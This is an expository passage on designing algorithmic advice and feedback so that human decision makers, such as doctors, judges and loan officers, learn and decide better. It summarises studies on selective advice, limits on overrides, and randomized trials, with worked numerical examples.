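The information an algorithm shows people can also affect how much they learn. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) studied this with a mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In the model, a doctor predicts each patient's risk from medical tests, and an algorithm chooses which tests she sees. The algorithm is given both the true importance of each test and the doctor's estimate of it. Each time she uses a test, her estimate of its importance gets closer to the truth.

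If *a* is the true weight of a test and *h* is the weight the doctor gives it, her average squared error is:

error = sum of a² for the tests she doesn't see + sum of (a − h)² for the tests she sees

(This assumes that she knows the average risk and that the tests are unrelated to each other.) In the researchers' example, she overreacts badly to the most informative test:

| | True weight | Her weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
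|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show only tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Showing all three would give an error of 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 with no tests.

But if the algorithm always hides test 1, she never learns to use it. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she sees all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. If she sees only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Hiding test 1 therefore gives a lower total error over two patients, but showing all three tests gives a lower total over three or more.

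Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always do at least as well by showing the same set of tests for every patient as by starting with the easy tests and adding the hard ones later. The intuition is that waiting to show a hard test doesn't make it any easier to learn and only delays the benefit.

The best set depends on how fast the doctor learns and how much the designer cares about later patients. The model represents this concern as *patience*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each patient counts compared with the one before. If the doctor learns instantly, test 1 is worth showing when patience is above 0.64. If her error about the test's weight shrinks by only a tenth each time she uses it, patience has to be above 0.90. Patience can also stand for the chance that she will see another patient with the algorithm's help, in which case the two figures correspond to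 averages of about 3 and 10 patients. A hospital whose doctors stay for years therefore has more reason to teach, while one that relies on temporary staff may do better to show them what they already understand.

The model assumes that people always learn the truth if they use a piece of information often enough, and it doesn't specify what feedback they learn from. Much of the evidence on outcome feedback suggests that this assumption is optimistic. If the doctor's outcomes are so noisy or incomplete that she goes on overreacting to test 1, showing it adds 0.25 to her error for every patient, while hiding it adds only 0.09. Teaching with an algorithm therefore requires good outcome records. Even when teaching works, the first patients suffer from the doctor's mistakes while she learns, which is a good reason to let her practice on old cases.

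### Advice only when it seems to be needed

Noti and Yiling Chen had earlier built a system designed to help people with the current case but not to teach them. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people first predicted a defendant's risk themselves. The system then showed them the algorithm's prediction only if it estimated that doing so would improve theirs. It had learned when to do this from 6,250 predictions that other people had made without help.

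In the experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each judged 50 defendants. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80:

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

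The result in the last row isn't achievable because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it suggests that a better system could help a lot more. The real system showed its advice in 37% of cases, and its choice to show or withhold the advice was right 74% of the time.

When the system chose whether to show advice, people whose own prediction had differed from it copied it exactly 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always saw advice. Seeing advice less often may be part of the reason, because among people who got advice at random, those who happened to see less of it followed it more.

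Selective advice also seems to have helped people keep some of their own judgment. People who never saw advice predicted zero risk for a defendant in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its predictions almost never did. Those who saw advice selectively still predicted zero in 11% of cases. This is an advantage for people who need to notice when they know better than the algorithm.

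Participants saw no outcomes, and their first predictions became only slightly more accurate. Compared with people who always saw advice, those using the system wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high risk (23% against 38%) but missed more of those who went on to break the terms of their release (51% against 42%). A court would have to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

Some advice is useful mainly because the person will learn from the result, such as a suggestion to try an unfamiliar supplier. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested whether people follow such advice. In each round, participants made 70 choices among ten boxes that paid different amounts on average, and saw the payment after every choice. The algorithm recommended the box with the highest value of:

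expected payment + exploration weight × uncertainty about that payment

With a low weight, the algorithm was cautious and mostly suggested boxes that had given many points. With a high weight, it explored more and often suggested boxes people had rarely tried. Both versions earned about 61 points per choice in simulations. But people's choices matched the cautious version's advice 57 times out of 70 and the exploring version's only 35 times. People earned 60.4 points per choice with the cautious version, 60.0 with the exploring version and 58.9 without advice. The exploring version's gain over no advice could be due to chance.

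Bao and colleagues think people took consistent advice as a sign of expertise. The low match rate may also exaggerate people's resistance to the advice. If someone refused to try an unfamiliar box, the algorithm stayed as uncertain about it as before and would tend to recommend it again, so one refusal could count many times. Still, an organization that wants random checks should probably make them a fixed rule, because people may well ignore them if they are only recommended.

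### When something other than feedback works better

An organization may not need to teach people when to override an algorithm if it can limit when they are allowed to. In the example of 200 bail cases, if the court lets the judge override only when she has noted a fact that the algorithm lacks, she gets 160 right, the best result available to her, without learning anything about her record. The rule stops working once she starts noting trivial facts to get around it, so someone has to read the notes. Limits like this make most sense when the algorithm is clearly better in ordinary cases and people can easily show that a case is unusual. In many courts, the law would not allow such limits.

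Another option is to let only the best people override, but this works badly if the organization chooses them too soon. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers, of whom 10 are right in 55% of their overrides and 90 are right in 45%. The bank somehow learns every outcome, and after 100 overrides each, it lets only officers with a record above 50% continue overriding. About 8 of the 10 good officers will qualify, but so will about 12 of the 90 poor ones, by luck, so most of those still allowed to override will be poor at it. If the bank waited until each officer had made 500 overrides, nearly all of the good officers would qualify and only about one poor one would.

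The officers who lose their discretion should still record an initial judgment in every case. Otherwise the bank cannot tell whether they improve, so they cannot earn their discretion back.

The organization could also redesign the recommendation around the way people respond to it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats the result of giving advice as the sum of what would happen if everyone followed it and what people gain or lose by departing from it. Developers usually improve only the first part. In an online experiment, people made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was built on the assumption that people would listen only when they were unsure, so it focused on those cases. People who used it did better than both people alone and the best algorithm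 alone.

In the bail example, such an algorithm might make recommendations only in routine files. If the judge followed it there and used her own judgment in the rest, she would again get 160 cases right. This works only if the developers know in which kinds of cases judges tend to have private information, even though the algorithm lacks that information. When only people's unaided decisions are available, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from their past mistakes, assuming that people follow advice more readily where their unaided decisions are poor. Redesign is attractive when staff turnover is high, because new staff benefit from their first day.

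*Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) removes overrides altogether. Its system sends each case to a person or an algorithm, depending on which is predicted to do better. It learns from past decisions where outcomes are known only for the action taken. In tests on converted datasets, the system did better than people or the algorithm alone. But it assumes that past decisions didn't depend on relevant facts missing from the data. It is therefore better suited to work where people sometimes read the same evidence better than the algorithm than to work where they know things the algorithm doesn't.

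Feedback makes the most sense when people often have private information that is too varied to put into a rule, outcomes arrive fairly soon, and people stay in the job long enough to use what they learn. A bank's small-business lenders might meet these conditions if the bank also makes some loans at random, but judges deciding whom to detain mostly don't.

### Testing a feedback scheme

An organization can find out whether feedback works by randomly choosing who receives it. It should randomize people rather than cases, because a loan officer who learns something from a report about one loan will still know it when she considers the next.

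Trials that show advice in only some cases have a similar problem, because people might respond differently if they always saw it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) criticizes trials like the one in Dane County, where the judge saw the algorithm's advice only in even-numbered cases. Suppose a judge wants to treat everyone alike and follows advice only if she sees it in more than 60% of her cases. A trial that shows it in half of them will find no effect, although the advice would change her decisions if she always saw it. A trial could also overstate the effect, since people in Noti and Chen's experiment responded more to advice they seldom saw.

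Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They propose a design for trials of advice that would also suit feedback. A bank with 80 loan officers could divide them at random like this:

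| Officers | Feedback reports |
|---|---|
| 20 | Throughout the trial |
| 20 | None until the trial ends |
| 20 | Start at different dates |
| 20 | Get them from the beginning and stop at different dates |

The bank measures the overall effect of the reports by comparing officers who always get them with those who never do. If officers who have just started getting reports do better than those who have had them for a year, the effect is probably wearing off. If officers whose reports have stopped still do better than those who never had any, they have learned something that lasts.

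All 80 officers should record their first views and reasons, because writing these down could itself change their decisions. The bank should also record the algorithm's recommendation in every case, even when it hides the advice. It can then compare how often officers decide correctly when their first view differs from the recommendation. This measure is harder to game than override accuracy.

Suppose each officer has 100 such disagreements a year with known outcomes, and officers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Comparing two groups of 20 officers for a year would reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. If the bank also has each officer's results from the year before, it can adjust for them and detect a difference of about 6 points. The bank should therefore start keeping these records a year before it sends the first report.
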